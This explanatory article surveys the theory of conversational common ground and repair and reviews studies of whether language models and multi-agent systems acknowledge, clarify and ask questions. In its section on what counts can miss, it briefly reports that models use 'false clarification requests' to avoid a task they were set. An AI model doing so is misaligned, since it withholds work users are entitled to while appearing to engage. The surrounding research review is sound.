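# How language model agents establish or fail to establish common ground

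## How people reach mutual understanding, and what changes when the partners are language models

Common ground is what the partners in a conversation take to be shared between them, and take each other to take as shared. They build it up by grounding, a joint process in which one says something, the other gives some sign of having understood it or not, and the two clear up any trouble before they move on. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists developed both ideas from the 1960s onward to explain how people talk to people. (Computer scientists also use "grounding" for the linking of words to images or facts, which is a separate subject.)

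Researchers who study whether language model agents understand each other, and whether they notice when they don't, have taken many of their terms and tasks from the study of human conversation. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model run in a loop so that it can use tools, send messages and take several steps toward a goal. Developers now often set several agents to work on one task, and the agents coordinate by writing to each other.

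### Shared knowledge and its regress

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1978 that a speaker presupposes whatever he "takes for granted as part of the background of the conversation", and that he assumes his audience presupposes the same. An assertion adds its content to this background unless somebody rejects it. A year later, the philosopher David Lewis pointed out that speakers can also add things to the background without asserting them. If a remark needs a presupposition that is missing, listeners usually supply it. For example, "Even Connie has read Ulysses" adds the presuppositions that other people have read the book and that nobody expected Connie to.

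*Contributing to Discourse*, by the psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989), quotes both philosophers and identifies a gap in such accounts. They observed that most theories of discourse tacitly assume that a listener understands each utterance as the speaker meant it, and that a few assume this unless something goes visibly wrong. But suppose Ann says "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may hear "She's sleeping", think Ann means Diane, or think that Connie is leaving her husband. Ann and Bob then count different things as shared, and whatever they say next builds on that mismatch.

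So people have to check that they were understood, but it isn't clear where the checking can stop. If Ann needs to know that Bob understood, Bob may also need to know that Ann knows it, and so on. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyzes this problem for networks of computers that coordinate by sending messages. In its notation, E(p) means that everyone in the group knows p, E²(p) means that everyone knows that everyone knows p, and Eᵏ(p) repeats "everyone knows that" k times. The fact p is common knowledge only when Eᵏ(p) holds for every k.

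The upper levels can make a practical difference. Suppose two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both therefore know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice can't tell whether she is muddy, so she does not know whether Bob sees any mud. Their father now announces to both that at least one of them is muddy, and repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they themselves are. The first time, both say no. Alice infers from Bob's "no" that he sees mud on her forehead, and Bob reasons the same way, so the second time both say yes. Without the announcement they would have kept saying no however many times he asked, even though both already knew that at least one of them was muddy. It would not have helped if their father had told each of them privately.

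Messages that might get lost cannot reproduce the effect of that public announcement. Halpern and Moses show this with the coordinated attack problem, an old puzzle from the theory of operating systems. Two generals are camped on separate hilltops and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. General A sends a message to attack at dawn. He can't be sure General B will attack until he knows the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B knows that A won't attack without it, so B needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

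Induction shows that no number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. With no messages delivered, there is no joint attack. Suppose that k messages are not enough but k+1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals only attack together, the receiver must attack even if the last message never arrives. That message was therefore unnecessary and k would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, and a guaranteed joint attack needs infinitely many levels. More generally, messages over an unreliable channel cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge without them.

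This result concerns certainty, and Halpern and Moses went on to define weaker states of knowledge that real systems can reach. These states suit actions that must happen eventually or within some time limit, rather than at the same instant. People in conversation settle for an even looser standard. According to Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, speaker and listeners try to reach the mutual belief that the listeners have understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which they call the grounding criterion. Meeting it takes only belief, not the knowledge the generals wanted, and how much understanding is sufficient depends on the stakes. The gist is enough for gossip, but a telephone number has to be right to the digit. Two partners may also set different criteria, as when a father keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood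 the rules of a game long after the child is satisfied.

### How people add to common ground

Clark and Schaefer divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person presents an utterance to the other. In the acceptance phase, the other person gives evidence that they believe they have understood it. In a recorded exchange analysed by Clark and Brennan, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the last word. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara answers "no". Alan uttered a question at the start, but he succeeded in asking it only once Barbara began to answer. Until then, she was partway through four stages: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing, hearing the words correctly, and understanding what the speaker meant.

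Clark and Schaefer hold that people look for positive evidence of understanding, and do not simply wait for complaints. They list five kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- Continued attention: the listener keeps looking and listening as before.
- A relevant next contribution: the listener answers the question or takes the next step.
- Acknowledgement: a nod, "uh huh", "yeah".
- Demonstration: the listener shows what he or she took the speaker to mean, for instance by a paraphrase.
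- Display: the listener repeats all or part of the utterance word for word.

The generals' regress could arise here too, since the other person might miss any "uh huh". Clark and Schaefer argue that people avoid it by expecting weaker evidence at each step. For example, one caller reads out a book number, "F six two". The other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says "thanks very much", which accepts the "yes" by moving on. The chain usually ends after two or three rounds, with the weakest kinds of evidence.

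How much evidence of understanding people give depends on their purpose and the effort involved. In a set of British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back verbatim more than 70% of the time. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argued that people try to minimise their joint work, from the first word of a contribution to its acceptance by both sides. They called this the principle of least collaborative effort. An older view held that speakers minimise their own work by composing brief, adequate sentences. The principle explains why speakers so often offer something they know to be inadequate, such as "what's-his-name" or a description with a questioning intonation, and let the partner help. Working out a perfect description alone would take longer than settling on a rough one together.

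Their experiment has become the standard demonstration. Two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same 12 cards showing tangram figures, abstract silhouettes with no ordinary names. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange a shuffled set the same way. They could talk as much as they liked, and did the task six times with the same figures in new arrangements. Early descriptions were long and provisional. A director would describe one figure as a man reading with his book held to the left, the matcher would ask whether he was "kind of standing up", and the director would agree. By the last trial, a figure first described as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front was just "the ice skater". Directors used an average of about 41 words per figure on the first trial and about 8 on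 the sixth.

Part of such a fall could come from practice alone, since anyone gets quicker at describing the same 12 pictures. It is tied to common ground because the matcher helped develop the descriptions and could still pick the right card from the three words "the ice skater," which would have been much less informative to a newcomer.

The medium also affects how easy each of these moves is. Clark and Brennan compare media by eight properties: whether partners share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive messages as they are produced, can send and receive at the same time, keep their turns in sequence, can review messages later, and can revise them before sending. Face-to-face talk has only the first six, and email has only the last two. Saying "okay" at the right moment takes almost no effort in speech, but in typed conversation it may interrupt. When changing speakers is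 hard, people say more in each turn. When a partner cannot easily step in to fix a problem, people prepare their messages more carefully before sending them.

### Repair

Repair is the set of turns in which people point out and fix a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) gave the classic description in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, using tapes of everyday American talk. They distinguished the person who initiates a repair from the person who completes it, found every combination, and noted that some attempts fail. A speaker may do both ("this year, I mean this quarter"). A listener may initiate the repair and leave the speaker to complete it. For example, when Dan says that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?" and Dan changes his claim to "Well he was." A speaker who can't recall a name may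 get it from someone else. Occasionally a listener both initiates and completes the repair, replacing the speaker's "playing around" with "fooling around". Speakers repair their own talk far more often than others correct it, and usually within the same turn, while repairs that a listener initiates mostly take several turns.

Listeners can start a repair in several ways. "Huh?" or "What?" doesn't show which part of the utterance caused the trouble. With "Who?" or "Where?", the listener points to one item. Repeating part of the utterance, with a question word ("All the what?") or without one ("One ten?"), locates the trouble more precisely. With "You mean" plus a guess, the listener offers a complete understanding for the speaker to confirm. More specific formats show that the listener has understood more, and they leave the speaker less to redo. Most research on language models uses the term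 "clarification request" for a question of this kind that someone asks before acting on what a partner said.

Listeners often interrupt a conversation to clear up a problem in hearing or understanding, which is called initiating repair. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, sampled 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages from eight language families, including one sign language. They found 2,053 cases of listeners initiating repair, or about one every 1.4 minutes. People used the same three basic types in every language: an open request like "Huh?", a request about one specific part, and an offer of a candidate understanding. They tended to choose the most specific type they could, using "Huh?" mainly when noise, overlapping talk or some other activity had interfered. On average, the question and its answer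 together were about as long as the single turn they fixed.

The figure of 1.4 minutes is a poor standard for agents because it comes from relatives and friends chatting, often while cooking or eating. Much of their trouble was in hearing each other, a problem that hardly arises in text. Writing seems to change the pattern even for people. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) reports that the forum's users widely initiate repairs but often leave them uncompleted.

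### Grounding acts

The contribution model describes a conversation well after the fact, but it is hard to build into a system that has to decide what to do next. In *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, the computer scientist David Traum gives the example of a speaker who says "Move the boxcar to Corning" and then "and load it with oranges". The two utterances make up one presentation if the partner says "ok" only after the second, but two presentations if the partner also says "ok" in between. A listener who has heard only the first utterance cannot tell whether the presentation is complete. Traum therefore replaced the model's phases with a small set of acts, each of which can be performed in a single utterance. The categories that researchers now count in transcripts come from these acts.

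| Grounding act | What the utterance does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | Opens a new unit of content | "Move the boxcar to Corning" |
| Continue | Adds related content to the open unit | "and load it with oranges" |
| Acknowledge | Claims or demonstrates understanding | "OK" |
| Repair | Corrects an actual or possible misunderstanding | "Sorry, I meant the tanker" |
| Request repair | Signals a lack of understanding | "Which boxcar?" |
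| Request acknowledgement | Asks the partner for a sign of understanding | "Did you get that?" |
| Cancel | Abandons the unit and leaves it ungrounded | "Never mind" |

In Traum's model, each unit of content is in a definite state after every act. Once a speaker opens a unit, it needs the partner's acknowledgement. If the partner requests a repair, the speaker must make it, and the repaired unit then needs acknowledgement. Acknowledgement grounds the unit only provisionally, because either side can reopen it with a later repair. Traum admits that dividing content into just grounded and ungrounded is too coarse.

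Traum also criticised Clark and Schaefer's ranking of evidence on two points that bear on language models. First, a paraphrase is usually better evidence of understanding than a verbatim repeat, which shows only that the words were received. Second, a partner who carries on with the next step may have understood or may be oblivious. Traum's test is whether the next step would make sense only as a response to the earlier message. A short answer to a question passes because it would be incoherent without the question, but a remark that would have been just as relevant without the earlier message is weak evidence at best.

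### What is different about agents

A language model produces each output using only what it learned in training and its context, the text it is given at that moment. If an agent appears to remember something from an hour ago, a program has kept that text in the context or put it back, perhaps from a file of notes. Contexts have a limited size, so on long tasks the program may summarise or drop the older parts.

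When several agents work together, each normally has its own context and cannot see the others'. In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, talks to the user, divides up the work and writes an instruction for each part. A subagent carries out each instruction and sends back a report. The orchestrator may have read forty files and a long exchange with the user before writing a three-sentence instruction, but the subagent starts with little more than those three sentences. Depending on how the developer built the system, the subagent may not be able to ask questions before it starts.

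Communication between language models is closest to email on Clark and Brennan's list of properties. The partners share no place and cannot see or hear each other, so they lack the evidence of understanding that takes people the least effort, which is continued attention. Neither partner can notice a puzzled look, for example. A model can review a message for as long as it stays in the context, and can draft and revise before it sends. It also reads and writes a page in seconds, so a careful paraphrase or an extra question would take much less effort than it does for a person at a keyboard. However, a model may not weigh effort at all, since the principle of least collaborative effort is a generalisation about people.

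The coordinated attack problem is also different for language model agents. Messages between agents in one system are seldom lost, and their words arrive intact. That would almost solve the generals' problem, because a general who receives "attack at dawn" has understood it. Between agents, the remaining doubt is whether the reader took the words as the writer meant them, which is the top level of Clark and Schaefer's ladder, and a delivery receipt from the software can't resolve it.

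Copies of the same model add a complication with no close human parallel. Halpern and Moses, following earlier work by Clark and Catherine Marshall, mention that a group can come to have common knowledge through membership of a community, as all licensed drivers know what a red light means, or by being present together at an event. Two copies of one model belong to a very close community because they had the same training, but they may never have been present together at any event. When one copy writes an instruction that leaves something out, its own context fills the gap, while the copy reading the instruction has to fill it with a plausible guess from training. The guess will often be right, which is why such systems work as well as they do. When it is wrong, neither copy has any particular reason to notice. Overconfident uptake here means acting on a message, or agreeing to it, without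 enough evidence that it was understood or is correct.

An orchestrator that sends the same fact to five subagents separately is like the father in the muddy children puzzle when he takes each child aside. All five subagents have the fact, but none has grounds to rely on the others having it. A shared file only partly solves this. Halpern and Moses note that the levels of knowledge become equivalent when processors base what they know on a common memory, but agents read a file into separate contexts at different times, and some may not read it at all.

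Specialists have doubted that language models can ground anything in conversation unaided. In a summer-school course, *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, Jokinen and Traum (2026) asked whether language models can ground and gave two possible answers. One was no, and the other was yes, with added components such as a graph that records which items the partners have grounded. The failures they listed under "no" come from a 2023 paper on ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about 2026 models.

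### What would count as evidence that two agents have grounded something

Researchers have to infer common ground from a transcript, and Jokinen and Traum give a scale that helps. Material that gets no response is unacknowledged. An acknowledgement raises it to agreement by signal, and repeating it back raises it to agreement on content. Both are weaker evidence when the partner is a language model. A model can produce "Understood, I'll proceed" whether or not it has understood the message, and it can copy a sentence from the context without grasping it. Stronger evidence is a paraphrase that draws a consequence the sender left unstated, or a question that could only come from someone who had followed the rest of the message.

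Behaviour is better evidence of mutual understanding than talk, provided there is something to compare it with. Traum's test can be run as an experiment by withholding a message, or changing one detail in it, and checking whether the partner's actions change to match. If the actions stay the same, the message did not affect them. This control matters most in self-play, where a model's partner is a copy of itself, because two copies may agree without having told each other anything. Cross-play, which pairs different models, removes some of that agreement. A solo baseline, in which one agent gets all the information otherwise divided between the partners, helps to show whether a failure lies in the communication or in the task.

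Even then, success on an easy task may show only that nothing went wrong. In a harder test, researchers can include a problem, such as an ambiguous name or two conflicting documents, and check whether either agent raises it before acting. They can also ask each agent separately what its partner now believes, which tests the second level of the regress. The tangram task can be used almost unchanged. If the descriptions get shorter and the partner still finds the right figure, but a new agent given the same short description does not, the two agents have developed a shared understanding that they lacked at the start.

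## Counting acknowledgements, questions and repairs in transcripts

The easiest way to collect evidence about grounding is to count grounding acts, such as acknowledgements, questions and repairs. Researchers label each message in a transcript by grounding act and compare how often models and people perform each one. Most of these researchers have studied a model talking to a person, so their results apply only indirectly to agents that write to each other.

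### Models continuing human conversations

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 written conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave the conversation so far to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and had it write the next message. This paired each of their messages with one the model wrote from the same history.

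GPT-4 then labelled clarification requests, follow-up questions and acknowledgements in the messages. A teacher makes a clarification request, for example, by asking "Oh, like a head girl?" after a student claims to be the leader of the class. In a follow-up question, the asker treats the partner's message as understood and asks for more. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", counted only if the message did nothing else.

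| Share of messages, person / GPT-3.5 | Emotional support | Teaching | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.0% / 11.6% | 8.2% / 1.7% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% / 1.1% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% |
| Clarification request | 3.1% / 0% | 3.8% / 0.6% | 0.3% / 0% |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than human messages to contain a grounding act. This figure is the unweighted mean of the drops for follow-ups (64.3%), acknowledgements (83.4%) and clarification requests (84.8%), so the rarest act counts as much as the most common. The average also doesn't show that, in teaching, the model and humans asked follow-up questions at nearly the same rate.

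The model also used these acts at different moments than people did. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two parties agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and about 0 for clarification requests. People are an imperfect standard, since two people continuing the same emotional-support conversations reached a kappa of just under 0.4.

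The rule for acknowledgements probably widens the gap. It counts "I see" sent as a whole message, as people often do in a chat window, but not "I understand" when a chatbot follows it with a paragraph of advice. Many of the missing acts also had little to do with checking understanding. In a sample of cases where only the person had used an act, the most common omission (44%) was an acknowledgement that showed empathy, which two agents fixing a bug can do without. Missing clarification requests made up about 17%.

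### Both sides of real conversations

In that experiment the model's message led nowhere, so nobody could see whether a missing question did any harm. Logs of real conversations do show what happened next. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, labelled both sides of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, and of logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison they used MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant. They sorted the acts by how the conversation is going:

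- Advancing acts signal that the partner has been understood. They include the expected next turn, an acknowledgement and a follow-up request.
- Disambiguating acts deal with uncertainty. One is clarification, and another is the "overresponse", which supplies more than the partner asked for.
- Addressing acts respond to a failure. The user corrects the assistant, rephrases the request, or abandons the session and starts again.

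Users did most of the work of establishing common ground with the chatbots. Repairs and rephrasings made up about 23% of their turns, against about 7% of users' turns in MultiWOZ, where people played the assistants. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2% of theirs. Users also made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as the models, compared with 1.7 times as many as the assistants in MultiWOZ. The models overresponded in 45% of their turns, and the human assistants in 5%.

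Shaikh and colleagues describe models as three times less likely than humans to clarify. But this figure compares assistants with users, who have different roles in the conversation. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns. Their users may have made clearer requests, and the researchers warn against comparing the datasets directly. The high rate of user repair is better evidence that the models should have asked more, because users make repairs when something has gone wrong.

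Addressing acts also tended to cluster. In WildChat, the probability that a user's turn was an addressing act was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 right after another addressing act. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Early failures predict later ones but may not cause them, because a difficult request or a demanding user could produce both.

The researchers then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a small model, the forecaster, to predict from the user's message alone what kind of act the user would perform next. This is hard, and the forecaster scored 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5. They kept the messages on which it was right and most confident. To pass, a model must ask a follow-up question where the forecaster predicts an advancing act, and a clarification question where it predicts a disambiguating or addressing one. It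 must do neither where the forecaster predicts no act. For example, "I need to remove a heart" should get a clarification question, and a well-specified request to convert one programming data type into another should get a plain answer.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from random choice. Nearly all their correct responses came from not asking a question, since they were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and about 2% of the rest.

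The benchmark is clear evidence that these models rarely asked clarifying questions, but weaker evidence that asking would have been better. It counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, but a general answer is a sensible reply, and the user can still ask more. The published scores also only cover models up to early 2025.

### Evidence from 2026

More recent studies have used different tasks, so their rates can't be compared with the earlier ones. In the study closest to a conversation between agents, *Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model saw the same room from different viewpoints and had to answer a question about it by exchanging messages. Human pairs on the same task described things more precisely as they settled on a shared picture of the room, while the models kept exploring without converging. The human pairs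 also answered 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 72% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro with its thinking mode on. The models were also poor at the geometry, so the way they conversed can't explain the whole difference.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether grounding increases when it is most needed. The study paired GPT-4.1 with 40 people on a puzzle. A helper, who could see the target pattern, told a worker which four of 24 similar pieces to place and where. In half the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's board. In earlier studies, human pairs who lost this shared view made up for it by confirming and asking more. When GPT-4.1 was the worker, it asked for clarification less often without the shared view, and the human helper made repairs less often too. Acceptances like "done" dominated,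 and pairs solved fewer puzzles. In one exchange, a person asked "is that right?", and GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece instead of asking for a description.

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models 2,600 mathematical word problems that had no answer. The models handled between 18% and 45% of them correctly. Many of the wrong responses mentioned the difficulty (70% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% of those from GPT-4o) but still gave an answer. The instruction to mark a final answer in a box may have encouraged this.

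The researchers also challenged each answer, for example with "Are you sure?" GPT-4o kept its wrong answers to the unanswerable problems about three-quarters of the time. A version of DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, dropped 43% of its correct answers to the solvable problems when asked whether it was sure. So a model that responds readily to repair isn't necessarily a better partner, because it may abandon a correct answer.

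*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) reports that models giving emotional support rely on advice and ask fewer questions than people do. This fits the 2023 result, but the models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are much older than the paper.

### Does training cause the gap?

After initial training on text, developers usually train a chatbot to imitate example answers (supervised training), then adjust it toward the responses that raters prefer (preference training). Raters typically judge a single response to a single message, and at that point a complete answer looks more useful than a question. On this account, the model learns to answer before asking questions.

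Shaikh and colleagues (2023) tested how training affects grounding acts by training a small open model, Mistral 7B, and measuring it at ten points during each stage. More supervised training made no difference to how well the model's grounding acts matched people's, but more preference training made the match worse for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. In the preference data, questions were less common in the preferred responses (13.8%) than in the rejected ones (18.4%). A model had generated that data, but models trained on human preferences also performed fewer grounding acts, by an average of 7% or 12% depending on the training algorithm.

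Other results from the same experiments suggest that preference training is not the whole cause. Mistral's match with people got worse, but its acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19% of messages. Clarification requests were already scarce before preference training, at 0.5% of messages compared with 3% for people.

Shaikh and colleagues (2025) suggest an earlier origin, citing evidence that models lean toward following instructions even without being trained to, probably because the text they learn from contains so many instructional articles. Not all models ask too few questions. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite experiments in which models asked more clarification questions than people and kept asking more as the conversation went on.

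A simple instruction also changes how often a model performs these acts. When the 2023 team told GPT-3.5 to ask questions and acknowledge feelings, its follow-up questions in the emotional-support conversations rose from 11% of messages to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. It made few clarification requests, and their timing matched people's slightly worse than chance.

Preference training probably made the problem worse in models of that generation. It's less clear what the training of 2026 agents rewards, since much of it involves long tasks in which a wrong assumption can spoil the result. Developers can also change what raters see. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a method in which raters answer the model's question and read the model's response before stating a preference.

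### What the counts can miss

The two studies led by Shaikh disagree about acknowledgements. The 2023 study found that the model produced far too few, while the 2025 study found that models produced too many, which the researchers said gave a "false sense" of understanding. At least part of the difference comes from how the studies defined acknowledgements. The later study counted any opening that repeats the request, such as "I can help you write a story", even when the rest of the message went on to do the task. Many chatbots use such openings simply as a matter of style.

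Counts of questions can also be misleading. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) lists "false clarification requests" among the ways models avoid a task they have been set. A labeller that judges only the form of the message would count these requests as grounding.

Even a good clarifying question may lead people to trust the answer that follows too much. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions. Some of its recommendations broke a requirement that the person had been given at the start. Those who had answered questions felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones. They were most likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that a question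 had covered. An orchestrator might make the same mistake with a subagent that asks sensible questions, though the experiment did not test this.

The labels are another source of error. Researchers usually have a model assign them and check them against human labels with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect labelling. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 scored 0.85 on clarification requests when its prompt included examples, but only 0.40 without them. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 on a test set with just seven clarification requests. Even a low rate of false alarms can distort the count of a rare act. If 2% of turns are clarification requests, a labeller that wrongly adds 1% of the other turns raises the count by about half. Jokinen and Traum describe a typical error, in which models confuse questions that ask for clarification with questions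 that implicitly show the last message was understood.

Agents may also need different signals than people do. In the puzzle experiment, people began to refer to pieces by the ID numbers that GPT-4.1 used, as in "put ID0 on 0,0". Such messages leave little to clarify, so few questions may mean that the partners have found a precise way to write. An agent can also settle a doubt by opening a file, which does not appear in the conversation. An agent can read an overresponse that covers two readings of a request with very little effort, but this doesn't help when it has to act on just one of them.

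More grounding is not always better. In *Conversational Grounding in LLMs*, Elizabeth, Lecorvé and colleagues (2026) say that researchers still need to measure the drawbacks and usefulness of each act. They also note that studies define new acts or count different subsets of the old ones, which is another reason not to pool their rates.

### Can language models have common ground at all?

Some writers would reject counting acknowledgements, questions and repairs as a way to study common ground in language models. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that models "do language without a common ground". He defines common ground as fairly stable facts that each partner represents in their model of the world, including facts about what the other knows. Language models, he argues, have no world model and no facts, only patterns of words, so they can't have common ground. In his view,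 they appear to have it because they learned from conversations between people who shared common ground, and because people instinctively attribute a mind to anything that converses with them.

Worden attributes several failures of language models to a lack of common ground. He argues that a model states falsehoods because it and the user have no shared understanding that they are having a factual discussion. He also writes that a model can recite the rules of chess but can't finish a legal game.

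The usual reply is to define grounding by what the partners do. Elizabeth and colleagues distinguish three approaches, which look for common ground in conversational acts, in the partners' mental states, or in the outcome of a joint task. Worden's objection applies to the second. In 2025, Shaikh and colleagues explicitly did not claim that models have "genuine understanding" and used grounding acts only to describe the interaction. Poelitz and colleagues partly agree with Worden. They accept that a model can produce grounding acts by repeating words, without any common ground, so they also look at whether the partners coordinate their actions.

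The reply works for most practical purposes. If an agent acts on what its partner told it, keeps doing so later and fixes mismatches when they appear, the partner can rely on the agent, whatever happens inside it. Worden's evidence is also about behaviour, and it may not hold for better models. His claim that models hold no facts would need evidence from inside a model, but he infers it from the fact that they are neural networks trained on text. Successful outcomes alone don't establish common ground either, because partners can succeed by luck.

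The demand for stability is the easiest part of Worden's account to test. In one of the puzzle sessions, a person had GPT-4.1 place a striped piece and then told it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, GPT-4.1 placed the same piece unrotated, and the person had to repeat the correction.

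## Tests of whether agents ask when an instruction is unclear

Counts of questions in transcripts show that models seldom ask, but not whether asking would have helped. To find out, researchers take a task that an agent can do, remove part of the instruction or make it vague, and watch whether the agent asks, guesses or stops. Because they know what is missing, they can also measure how much it mattered. In nearly all of these experiments, a person, or a program simulating one, gives the instructions and answers any questions.

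### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the penalty for asking, is higher than the expected value of acting now. Suppose an instruction has two readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a correct act is worth 1 and a wrong act 0. Acting now on the likelier reading has an expected value of 0.7. After a clear answer, the agent acts correctly and gets 1, so asking is better if the penalty is less than 0.3.

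If a wrong act instead does damage and is worth −2, acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1, while acting after the answer is still worth 1. The answer is therefore worth 0.9, and asking is worthwhile if it loses less than that. The agent is as unsure as before, but the answer is worth three times as much. The value of an answer is the probability of acting wrongly without it, multiplied by the difference in value between a right act and a wrong one.

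This assumes that the answer will make the instruction clear. If there is only an even chance that the partner can clarify it, the limits halve to 0.15 and 0.45. It also assumes that the agent has no easier way to find out, such as opening a file. None of the experiments below measures the burden of a question in the same units as success, so they can't show exactly how often an agent should have asked.

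### Noticing an ambiguity without asking about it

An agent that doesn't ask may have missed the ambiguity or noticed it and carried on. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to tell these cases apart with 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each version of the film. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous.

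Nine of the ten models labelled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. When answering the same questions, no model asked for clarification more than 5% of the time. GPT-4.1 recognised 75.5% of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on 0.3% of them. Most models asked less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages.

However, the models recognized ambiguity less well than the paper's title suggests, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4.1 did so for 52% of clear questions, and Qwen2.5-14B did so for 68%, nearly the same as its rate for ambiguous ones (70%). The judging prompt also listed ways a question can be ambiguous, while the answering prompt told the model to answer. Still, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both about 24 percentage points more likely to call an ambiguous question ambiguous than a clear one, and very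 little of that difference appeared in what they asked.

### Removing information from long tasks

A wrong assumption matters more in a long task than in a question about a film, because an agent can build dozens of steps on it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 underspecified variants of tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (using software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated firm) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code). They had a model find the parts of each instruction that gave the goal, a constraint, an input or background context, and then deleted one or two of them.

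Deleting words doesn't always make a task unclear, so the researchers ran agents on each variant several times. They classed 121 variants as outcome-critical because every run failed, and 94 as divergent because the results varied. The other 70 were benign because agents reliably worked out what was missing. The researchers discarded variants in which the deletion had produced a different valid task, as when "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users".

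Agents could question a simulated user, a model that had the original instruction and answered only about the deleted parts. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 tasks in at least one of three tries when it had the full instructions. With parts deleted, it solved 47% when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points from being able to ask, but Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions, gaining 0.17 points per question compared with 0.07 for GPT-5.2.

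How often a model asks depends heavily on the set-up. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same models on variants of seven TheAgentCompany tasks from the same collection, again with a simulated user.

| Share of runs with a question | MCP-Atlas (Pu and colleagues) | SWE-Bench Pro (Pu and colleagues) | TheAgentCompany (Pu and colleagues) | TheAgentCompany (Gulati and colleagues) |
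|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 81% | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 79% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 asked most often and Gemini 3 Flash least often in both studies, but the rates differed greatly between the two. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of runs in one study and 23% in the other. Both studies used tasks from the same benchmark but selected them differently, which may explain part of the gap.

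*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four agent frameworks (the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools). Each of 48 tasks had a full version and six versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. Three runs of every combination made 20,160 runs in total.

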